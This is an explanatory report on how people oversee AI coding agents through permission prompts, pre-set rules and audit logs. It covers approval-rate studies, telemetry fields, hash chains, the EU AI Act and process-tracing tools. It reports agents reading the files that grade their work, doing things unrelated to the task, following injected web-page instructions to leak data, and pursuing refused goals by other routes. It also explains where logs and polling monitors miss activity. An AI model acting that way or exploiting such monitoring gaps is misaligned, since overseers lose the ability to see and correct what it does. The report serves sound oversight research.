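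People habituate to security warnings, responding less as the warnings repeat. In a 2015 brain-scanning study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning. The results from Anthropic's testers fit this pattern, since they caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and 5% later. But even early on, they approved it about 83% of the time. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so the early figure is the closer comparison, and their catch rate was still more than 40 percentage points higher. Growing tired of prompts during the session therefore cannot be the main explanation for the gap, though testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work.

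People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying hard to find them. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers did a task similar to checking luggage on an X-ray screen. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

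If people caught more simply because bad actions were more common, Yan's screened group should have done better than the per-action group. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts the screened group saw, compared with 39% in the per-action group, and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. But they approved slightly more overreach than the per-action group, at 46.1%. Unwanted actions were common in both groups, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens when they fall to one or two in a hundred. It does give some reason to doubt that people will read prompts more carefully if a model removes the harmless ones first.

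**Instructions and competing work.** Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Before starting, they also answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, including whether it should read their private messages without being asked and whether it should permanently delete an old record. The overreach that followed was much like what these questions described. Anthropic's testers had no such preparation, and each prompt interrupted their coding. In the flight experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described earlier, people largely stopped missing faults when monitoring was their only job.

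**Type of danger.** Participants in Yan's per-action group approved the airport call four times as often as the public post, although the interface and instructions were the same. Whether people stop an action depends on what it does, and also on whether they can tell what it does. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but a developer has to know that `git push --force` can overwrite colleagues' work on a shared server. Yan kept the technical names of tools in a separate window that participants could open. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers would review requests more closely and make better decisions if the prompt previewed an action's effects.

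The most likely explanations for the gap seem to be competing work, technical wording and the rarity of dangerous commands, but neither experiment varied these one at a time. Researchers could do so by showing developers the same commands with and without a plain description of their effects, or by planting more dangerous commands in some sessions than in others. A company could also test its developers' attention on projects that matter to them by planting harmless test prompts in their sessions, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails.

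Ordinary work with a coding agent resembles Anthropic's study on most of these points. Dangerous commands are rare, sessions can be long, prompts are technical, and the developer usually has other things to do. The study's 13.6% is therefore probably the better estimate for routine prompts, although developers who know their own project may do better. Yan's results suggest that people can stop a much larger share of dangerous actions when they understand the request and have nothing else to do.

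Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and in March it acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Personal review makes sense if the reviewer sets aside time to examine the change. But turning permission prompts back on during a busy session would recreate the conditions in which testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

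### Why rules set in advance protected less

If people cannot judge every request well as it arrives, they could instead decide beforehand what an agent may do. In Yan's rules group, each participant chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act in four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The assistant took all other actions automatically, but all seven cases of overreach were in these four categories.

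The rules group stopped less overreach than the others. After adjustment for differences between the actions, it stopped 20.1 percentage points less than the per-action group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. It also stopped 14.5 points less than the screened group, but that difference was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for making several comparisons. (Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, which weakened the random assignment, but found a similar pattern among the 94 participants from the original random sample.)

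Most of the rules left the decision open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The group faced 245 overreach actions in total, which these rules handled as follows:

- "Never" rules blocked 31 actions.
- "Allow" rules let 15 actions run automatically.
- "Ask" rules sent 199 actions back to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66.

Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, 90% therefore had a person's explicit approval.

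This explains why the rules did not block more, but not why participants approved a larger share of the requests they still saw. The most cautious people might have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts. That could explain only part of the difference, because 60% of all overreach actions in the rules group went ahead, even counting those the rules blocked, compared with 40% in the per-action group. Participants in the rules group don't seem to have rushed either. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight in the per-action group, though their average leaves out five of the simplest actions, which they never saw. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but we cannot tell from Yan's data.

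The disadvantage of choosing "ask" was clearest in the private-information category, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, since participants could not know in advance that both actions would be overreach. In the other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 required actions across the group. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient but asking about new ones.

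The rules also did not clearly save time. Participants who used them answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they also had to set the rules, so their total time was 129 seconds, compared with 142 in the per-action group. That difference is uncertain, though it might grow over a longer period because people set the rules only once.

Yan's findings come from everyday tasks and four broad categories. Developers can write much more precise rules for a coding agent, such as one that blocks a single command or folder. The experiment still gives a reason to check what a rule does before counting it as protection. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the person is busy with something else, and a rule that allows every Python program lets the agent run any of them without asking.

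### What developers say they do

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers on how often they approved seven types of agent action this way. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often did so for at least one type, compared with 67% of other respondents. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

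Respondents were somewhat more careful with obviously sensitive actions. About 21% often approved requests to read passwords, keys or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet or other outside services. Respondents who inspected diffs were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Seeing concrete changes might encourage people to check actions, or careful people might simply do both.

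Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. The survey data don't show which came first, and a developer might, for instance, have learned about an incident by causing one. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

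These answers don't necessarily describe mistakes, because approving a familiar, low-risk command after a glance can be sensible. Wu and colleagues did not ask what happened after the approvals. They also did not ask about rules that approve commands in advance, so two developers who gave the same answer might see very different prompts.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, looked more closely at how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited volunteers for both groups, largely through professional contacts and online communities.

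In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.) About a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter concentrated on the command or title. Respondents probably overstated their care somewhat. In answer to a separate question about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

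Respondents mostly relied on quick signs of risk. More than three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to approve an action in a controlled or isolated environment. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights.

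These shortcuts let people focus their limited attention where damage seems most likely, but they work only if the danger is visible in the request. A read-only command can expose a password if the agent later sends what it read elsewhere. An ordinary-looking test command can contact a remote server, as in the running example. People also have to apply the shortcuts consistently. Most testers approved Anthropic's planted commands, which Anthropic described as clearly dangerous.

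People may not notice when their checking falls short, so a supervisor's feeling of being in control is a poor measure of how many bad actions get through. In Yan's experiment, participants in all three groups reported high control, although the rules group had let through much more overreach. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a similar problem among 36 people who checked agents' finished work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but missed defects because they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed them. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though their success at finding defects varied substantially.

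Even a correct refusal may not keep an agent within the limits a person meant to set. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected those limits. Because a model typically tries another approach after a refusal, a developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may also need to tell it not to get the password by other means, and check what it tries next.

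## What do audit logs record, and who reads them?

An audit log is a stored record that lets someone establish later who did what and when, such as what an agent tried after a refusal. No single log does this for a coding agent. The harness, the version-control system, the operating system and outside services each keep their own records, with different fields and different people in charge.

### The logs one by one

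| Log | Main fields | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls, results | The developer | 30 days by default in Claude Code | What did the agent ask the harness to do, and what came back? |
| Harness telemetry | Event, time, session, tool, duration, permission decision | Whoever sets up the export | As long as the receiving system keeps it | Which agents used which tools across the company? |
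| Version-control history | Changed lines, author, time, message | Developers and the repository's administrators | Usually as long as the project | How did the code change? |
| Operating-system audit | Process, parent process, user account, program, files | The machine's administrator | Until new entries overwrite it | Which process ran this program or changed this file? |
| Cloud log | Credential, operation, resource, time | The cloud account's administrator | 90 days in the default event history of Amazon's cloud | Which account deleted this server? |
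| Network log | Addresses, ports, time, amount of data | The network team | Whatever the organisation chooses | Did this machine contact that server, and how much did it send? |

The session transcript gives the fullest account of what the agent requested, but it is easy to alter. Any program running under the developer's account, including commands the agent runs, can usually change Claude Code's plain-text transcript. Codex's local files are equally exposed because, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex stores them in the developer's home folder.

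Version-control history records only committed changes, so it omits any file that the agent created and deleted between commits. Git, the most common version-control system, takes the author's name from a setting on the machine. An agent's commit therefore carries the developer's name, although some agents add a line naming themselves as co-author.

Cloud logs have the same problem, because an agent that uses the developer's credentials appears in them as the developer. A company can largely solve this by giving agents their own accounts. Cloud logs also vary in detail. Amazon's default event history includes the deletion of an entire database server, but not a query that deletes every row in the database.

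On Linux, an administrator has to write rules for what the operating-system audit records. The usual default is to keep five 8 MB files and overwrite the oldest, so a busy machine may lose its records quickly unless something copies them elsewhere.

### What Claude Code and Codex export

Harness telemetry is the easiest log for a company to collect from many developers at once. Claude Code and Codex both export it through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such data to a central system. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes the standard's conventions for generative AI, which cover how programs report model calls, agent runs and tool calls.

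Claude Code and Codex use a common standard but don't report the same things. Claude Code reports a finished tool call as `claude_code.tool_result` and Codex as `codex.tool_result`, with different fields, so a company that uses both has to translate between them. The comparison below is based on OpenAI's page and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Export of log events | Off until someone turns it on | Off until someone turns it on |
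| Text of the developer's prompts | Left out by default | Left out by default |
| Finished tool call | Tool name, success, duration, size of input and output | Success, duration, a snippet of the output |
| Permission decision | Accepted or rejected, with one of six sources | Approved or denied, by a setting or by the user |
| Can a project's own settings turn the export off? | Yes, unless an administrator has locked it | No |

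By default, Claude Code's log event for a shell command doesn't include the command itself. An administrator can add the full command with one setting. Recording the output requires another setting and a tracing feature that is still in beta, and Claude Code records output only for calls that succeed. If a call fails, the company gets at most the error message.

The permission field also doesn't always show whether a person approved a particular action. In Anthropic's logs, "config" as the source of a decision can mean an allow rule, the permission mode, a company policy or an earlier approval in the same session, and the event doesn't indicate which. For example, if a developer once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test`, later runs appear as "config".

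### A thin entry and a sufficient one

Suppose the subagent in the running example runs `npm test` and the tests fail. With the default fields, and invented values, Claude Code's event would look roughly like this:

```
time:         2026-10-05 09:14:32
session:      7f3a
user:         dev@example.com
tool:         Bash
success:      false
error type:   ShellError
duration:     8.4 seconds
input size:   63 bytes
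permission:   accept (config)
```

The entry establishes that a shell command failed after eight seconds. The command could have been a test run or a failed attempt to delete a database. An investigator could reconstruct the action from an entry like this one:

```
time:         2026-10-05 09:14:32
session:      7f3a, tool call 14
request:      "fix the failing test", from dev@example.com
agent:        test subagent, started by the main agent in tool call 12
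command:      npm test
folder:       /home/dev/shop
code version: commit a41c9e2, plus a copy of uncommitted changes
permission:   allowed by the rule "npm test", added by dev@example.com
result:       exit code 1, 3 tests failed, full output in file 14
processes:    shell 5120, Node 5121
```

The code version matters because `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines, and the agent may have just changed that script. An investigator can use the process IDs to find the connection to the remote server in the operating system's audit log.

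*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar entry with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the automatic checks it went through, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, which information the agent had used, which version of the software was running, and which agent had delegated the work. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies between models and providers may forbid customers to log it.

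### Coverage and fidelity

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, use two measures to separate a missing entry from a thin one:

- **Action coverage** is the number of relevant actions that appear in the log in any form, divided by the number that took place. The organisation decides which actions are relevant.
- **Record fidelity** is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that survive in the log, averaged over the actions that appear there.

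The invented log below covers five actions from the running example. Here, an investigator needs the same four fields for each action, a simplifying assumption that keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Action | Who | Exact action | When | Result | Fields kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent starts the subagent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Subagent runs `npm test` | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 of 4 |
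| Test process writes a results file | No | No | No | No | No entry |
| Test process contacts the server | No | No | No | No | No entry |
| Main agent edits `auth.ts` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 4 |

Three of the five actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 60%. Record fidelity is the average of 100%, 50% and 75%, which is 75%. The log contains 9 of the 20 fields an investigator would want, or 45%, which equals action coverage multiplied by record fidelity.

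Now suppose the company turns on full commands, and then adds an operating-system audit that records the exact action and time for the two missing events:

| Logging | Action coverage | Record fidelity | Share of all needed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| With full commands | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| With full commands and operating-system audit | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The last step clearly improves the log, yet fidelity falls because the new entries are thin. A company that tracked only fidelity would think its log had got worse. A more basic problem is that nobody can calculate coverage from the log alone, because it doesn't show how many actions are missing. A company could estimate coverage by running an agent on a test task with known actions, or by comparing the log with an independent one.

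A log can score high on both measures and still lack the information needed to answer a particular question. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can check compliance from the log, however many events it holds. For example, a company that requires human approval for every deployment needs a field that identifies who approved each one.

Nian and colleagues give only indirect evidence about existing systems and didn't measure coverage or fidelity in any agent in commercial use. They compared 11 earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks, mostly from research, with five requirements for a usable audit, and found that none met all five. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against undetected changes. They also cite a scan of six open-source agent projects with their own security tool, which found 617 possible security problems,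 such as unchecked input. Such flaws make trustworthy records less likely, but they don't show what the projects log. The count is uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another agent platform with a later version, the tool classed 90% of its raw findings as probable false alarms.

Their evidence that better logs add little delay is more direct, though it again comes from a tool they built. The tool checked each tool call before it ran and recorded the full arguments, the result and the decision, which added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply, so a developer wouldn't notice the delay.

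### What a hash chain proves

Even a detailed log is poor evidence if someone could have edited it. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

stored hash in entry 3 = H(entry 2)

If someone later edits entry 2 to hide a command, the entry's hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 3. Correcting that copy changes entry 3's own hash, which breaks the link from entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

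A person who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the chain reveals tampering only if somebody else has a copy of a recent hash. Git commits form this kind of chain because each commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the commit before it. A developer can use `git push --force` to replace the shared history with a different, equally consistent one, but colleagues who still have the old commits can tell that it changed.

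Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that regularly publishes a hash on a public blockchain, so that two organisations in a dispute don't need to trust each other's records. The system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, as the mathematics would suggest. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30. For audits within one company, they think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

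With a trusted copy of a hash, an auditor can show that the entries leading up to it haven't changed since someone made that copy, but not that they were true or complete. If the test's connection to the server never produced an entry, the next recorded event follows the previous one and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals and offer no guarantee for entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine. Adding protection later doesn't repair an old log either, because a signature can't reveal changes made before the signing, as Nian and colleagues point out.

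### What people use logs for

**Debugging** is the most ordinary use. A developer reads the transcript to find out why an agent went wrong, usually soon afterward. Companies also look for patterns across many sessions. For Cowork, its agent for general office work, Anthropic suggests using exported events to find frequently used tools, common errors, and costs per user or team. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, want to answer questions such as how often an agent abandons its plan after the first step. These uses make agents cheaper and more reliable, but they don't require anyone to look for harmful actions.

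Alerts draw attention to selected events. Claude Code can export an event when the permission mode changes, so a security team could receive an alert whenever a developer turns off permission prompts. An alert for a dangerous command is harder to set up because the default event doesn't contain the command. Codex sends its events in batches, so an alert based on them may arrive after the action has finished.

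In **spot checks**, a reviewer reads a random sample of sessions in full. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If 1% of sessions contain a harmful action, a reviewer who reads 50 random sessions has about a 39% chance of reading at least one that does. The reviewer would have to read about 300 sessions to raise that chance to 95%, and would still have to recognise the harmful action. Companies can improve the odds by sampling riskier sessions more often, such as those involving production systems.

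Reconstructing an incident demands the most from a log, because investigators need details of events that nobody considered important at the time. The log's format also matters. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searching structured fields for automatic checks returned only relevant entries, while in a text search for the same information, only about one in 77 of the entries returned was relevant. The workloads were artificial, so the gap may differ on real logs.

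Companies also keep logs for **compliance**, to show customers, auditors or regulators that they followed their own rules or the law.

### Who reads them

Two surveys seem to disagree about how many developers use logs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 20% of developers (41 of 203) reported logging or auditing agent actions, which the researchers found surprisingly low. But in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% of the 115 practitioners said they checked the agent's reasoning trace, logs or trajectory (the sequence of steps it took).

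The two questions were about different activities. Wu and colleagues reported logging as one of several precautions against risk, along with restricting an agent's access and requiring approval for risky actions. Salerno and colleagues asked how people review and understand an agent's work, and combined reasoning, logs and trajectory in one answer. A developer who scrolls back through the session to see why a test failed could truthfully answer yes to the second question but no to the first.

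Neither figure measures how many agents leave a log. Claude Code saves transcripts by default, and 79% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey used it, so far more than 20% probably had records on their machines. Some may also work for companies that collect telemetry without their knowledge. The 20% is better read as the share who treat logging as a deliberate precaution. The 67% covers people who look at some part of the trace, but the survey doesn't measure how much they read or how often.

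### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets logging and oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
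| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, noticing anomalies, staying aware of over-reliance, overriding its output and stopping it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

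Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. For most systems, Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain, which leaves unclear whether an entry without the command would be enough. Article 14 requires more than displaying permission prompts. If reviewers approve most dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a provider would struggle to argue that the prompts alone make oversight effective.

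These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with a use that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

Many coding agents will remain outside these rules after those dates. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, but not general software development. A developer can use a coding agent to build a high-risk recruitment system without making the agent high-risk, although the finished system would have to comply. An agent could be high-risk if its provider intends it to act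 as a safety component in running an electricity grid. Contracts, security standards and company policy are likely to determine what gets logged for ordinary coding agents.

### The privacy cost

The fields that make a log useful to an investigator also make it dangerous to leak. If an agent reads a file of passwords, a log that stores tool results will contain a copy of them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry*, warns that exported Codex results can include the contents of sensitive files even when the developer's prompts are left out. He recommends filtering the data before it leaves the company's collection system, using patterns that match the usual format of access keys. Such a filter won't recognise a customer's medical history or a password made of ordinary words.

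Logs also contain data about the developers. Niemi, writing for Elastic, which sells software for analysing logs, notes that every event Claude Code exports includes the user's identity, such as an email address. Claude Code can also export active time, separating a person's typing and reading from the agent's working time. A manager could use these data to compare employees, even if the company introduced the log for security. If the employer uses an AI system to evaluate workers from such data, that system may be high-risk under the AI Act, even though the coding agent is not.

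European data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with detailed audit records, but leave the solution to future work. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a partial solution, a system that encrypts the content of each event separately. A company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the rest stay unreadable. This works only while the company chooses what to disclose, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a court order, can read every event in it.

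A simpler approach is to keep full commands and output for a few weeks, with access limited to a small team, and to keep less detailed entries for longer. The company then has to notice an incident before it deletes the full records.

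## How can a log differ from what the machine did?

A company can keep every log entry its agents produce and still be wrong about what happened on the machine. Wong and Chen distinguish reported activity from observed activity and warn against using either as proof of the other.

Suppose the main agent in the running example has edited `auth.ts` and reruns `npm test`. The harness logs the command and a message that all tests passed, but that doesn't prove any test ran. Some build tools store earlier results and print them again when they detect no relevant change. If the project's settings leave `auth.ts` off the list of files to check, the tool will print the earlier passing result without starting a test process.

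Suppose the operating-system record contains a Node process that connected to a remote server at 09:14. It could belong to the subagent's test run, to a second agent, or to the developer's editor, which may run tests in the background. All three use the developer's account, so the account name doesn't identify which one started the process.

### Activity inside one tool call

A single log entry can leave out much of what happened, because it holds only the command and what it printed. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records network traffic and system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. In one task, Codex had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. It ran a short piece of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The session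 transcript contained one action, while the system record contained 35 connections.

The system record can also show that less happened than the log suggests. Later in the same run, the agent started a script for searching Google Scholar. The command alone would lead a reader to assume that the script had contacted Google, but it failed because a software component was missing, and the system record contained no connection from it. (The transcript did include the error message, so a careful reader could have worked this out.)

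Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models, then looked at the tasks where all three runs had passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files that graded its work. They compared the system record with test results, not with transcripts, so a person reading the transcripts might have found some of this. But a supervisor who checked only whether the tests passed would have missed all of it.

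Operating-system records also have gaps, particularly about content. AgentSpy records that a process opened a file but not the individual reads that follow, and Wong and Chen's system also records the opening but not the data. If a test process opens a customer file and then contacts a server, the record doesn't show whether any customer data left the machine. To find out, an investigator would need the content of the traffic or the server's log.

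### Services on someone else's machine

Local records don't cover what happens on a remote server. When the test requests sample data from the server, a local recorder can store the address and the time, but the server may also change a database or start its own processes. Only the server's operator can log those actions, and a customer usually has no independent record to compare with the operator's.

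In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, which sells security training, found that audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot were sometimes incomplete. This product is an office assistant, separate from the coding agent GitHub Copilot. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot sometimes used a file's contents in an answer although the audit record didn't mention the file. Microsoft's documentation states that each record includes references to all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer a request. Korman noticed the omission while testing a feature that relied on the log, and concluded that it could happen by chance in ordinary use.

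The published accounts describe the symptom but not the code that caused it. They suggest that the list of files depended on how Copilot put its answer together, when it should have depended only on which files Copilot opened.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the repair, in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This is independent confirmation of the fix, though it covers a single request.

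The repair did not restore the missing entries. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so customers' records may have been incomplete for a year or more. Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, and it assigned no CVE number, the public identifier for tracking security flaws. A customer who later searched old records for a confidential file could therefore have taken an empty result as evidence that Copilot never opened it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its AI incident register, mentions no specific harm.

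*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026), written for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reports that another Microsoft product failed to log some documented events. The product logged them after a fix, but later logged two of them inconsistently. Since a log that passes one test can fail later, a company that depends on a provider's log could regularly perform a few known actions and check that each one appears.

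### Several agents in one process

A harness can run several agents inside one process. The operating-system record then contains only that process, so it can't separate the agents on its own. Wong and Chen encountered this when they tested their system, ExecWeave, with AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. ExecWeave linked agents to processes three times, and all three links led to the same process.

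The same difficulty arises when a main agent and its subagent run commands through one harness. An investigator can trace a Node process back to the shell that started it and then to the harness, but this does not show which agent ran the command. *Right to History* (2026) makes a similar point about Linux's audit system, which can record that a process opened a file or started a program but cannot link that event to a specific agent action.

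One remedy is to label each action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends that the software in charge of the agents pass stable identifiers into tool processes and logs. In the running example, the harness could start the subagent's test with the label "tool call 14", and any process that inherited the label would be easy to trace. This works only as long as each program passes the label on, and a remote server may ignore it. Wong and Chen add that a shared identifier shows that two records belong together, not that one event caused the other.

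A simpler option is to give each agent its own virtual machine, as Bühler and colleagues did. They could attribute all activity under the agent's account to that agent because nothing else was using the account. This method rules out the developer's editor as the source of an action, but it doesn't identify which tool call caused the action.

### Processes too brief to catch

Some monitoring programs poll, meaning they list the running processes at regular intervals. They are easy to install on different operating systems, but they miss any process that starts and ends between two listings.

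A simple model gives the chance of detection. Suppose a program polls every 500 milliseconds (ms) and a process runs for 263 ms. The program detects the process only if it started during the 263 ms before a poll. If the process is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance is 263 ÷ 500, or about 53%. A process that lasts longer than the interval is always running during at least one poll, so the chance cannot exceed 1:

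chance of detection = process duration ÷ polling interval, up to a maximum of 1

Wong and Chen measured detection directly. Their test program started a short-lived process at a random moment, and they checked whether ExecWeave's polling collector recorded it. They repeated this 30 times for each combination of duration and interval. The table compares their published results with the model's predictions:

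| Measured duration | Polling interval | Predicted | Observed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.75 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.73 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.61 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 |

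The model's predictions match the general pattern, and five of the six fall within the confidence intervals. With 30 trials per combination, the difference between 0.53 and 0.43 could easily be chance. The discrepancy in the first row is harder to attribute to chance, because the predicted 0.82 lies above the whole interval.

Two features of the measurement probably explain much of that shortfall. First, the collector has to wait for the operating system to give it processor time before each poll, so a nominal interval of 20 ms can be longer in practice. An actual interval of about 27 ms would reduce the prediction to 0.60.

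The second is that the measured duration overstates how long the process was visible. The program that started the process timed it from launch until it received notice that the process had ended. In the first row, the process was set to wait for only 5 ms, and the other 11 ms went on starting up, shutting down and reporting back. If the process was visible for 12 of the 16 ms, the prediction would again be 0.60. A difference of a few milliseconds changes the prediction a lot at a 20 ms interval but hardly at all at 500 ms, which fits the larger shortfall in the first row.

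One command can start many brief processes, and a supervisor's log may miss most of them. If `npm test` starts 40 helper processes that last 50 ms each and the collector polls every 500 ms, the log will probably include only about four of them. Faster polling would catch more but use more computing time. Recorders that respond to each event as it happens, such as Linux's audit system, avoid this gap, but they can lose events when too many arrive at once.

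### When the wrong process fits

A missed process leaves a gap in the record and can also cause a monitoring tool to attribute activity to the wrong agent. ExecWeave's optional matching step takes a command the harness reported and searches for a compatible process, mainly by program name and arguments. The search covers at most the next three seconds and stops sooner if the tool call finishes or another command begins. If exactly one process fits, ExecWeave links it to the command and marks the link as inferred. If several fit, it makes no link.

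Wong and Chen tested this rule on artificial event sequences with known answers. When several compatible processes were present, ExecWeave correctly made no link, while a version that had to choose the nearest process made false ones. But when they removed the true process and left one look-alike, ExecWeave could link the command to the look-alike.

This could happen in the running example if the collector missed the subagent's brief Node process but recorded another that the developer's editor had started at about the same time. The editor's process would then be the only candidate, so ExecWeave would attribute its files and connections to the subagent. The rule protects against ambiguity only when the competing processes appear in the record.

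The tests don't show how often this would happen in real work. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did just as well, so the tests also give no reason to think the more elaborate matching is more accurate. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an "unknown", which seems right for any log a company might use to assign blame. An investigator should treat an inferred link as a lead to check against other evidence.

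### Matching model traffic to machine activity

Other systems use the model's messages instead of the harness's log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the messages between the agent and the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or make connections.

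To link the two streams, AgentSight combines three clues:

- **Ancestry:** whether the agent's process started the process in question, directly or through others.
- **Timing:** whether the action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 ms.
- **Matching text:** whether a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the action.

In the running example, all three clues would link the shell process to the reply that requested `npm test`. The later connection to the server is harder to link because it may come several seconds after the reply, and its address appears in a test file rather than in the reply. That leaves only ancestry, which is enough if one test is running. If two subagents run the same tests at the same time, the connection could plausibly trace back to either one's reply.

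Zheng and colleagues demonstrated AgentSight in three case studies. In one, an agent followed malicious instructions from a web page, and AgentSight combined 521 recorded events into 37 that covered the run from the first web request to the data leak. The others involved an agent that kept repeating a failed search and a group of six agents that interfered with each other. These cases show that the method can produce a useful account of a run. But the researchers didn't count how many links were wrong or missing, so their evidence doesn't support calling the links definitive.

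### Effects after the agent has stopped

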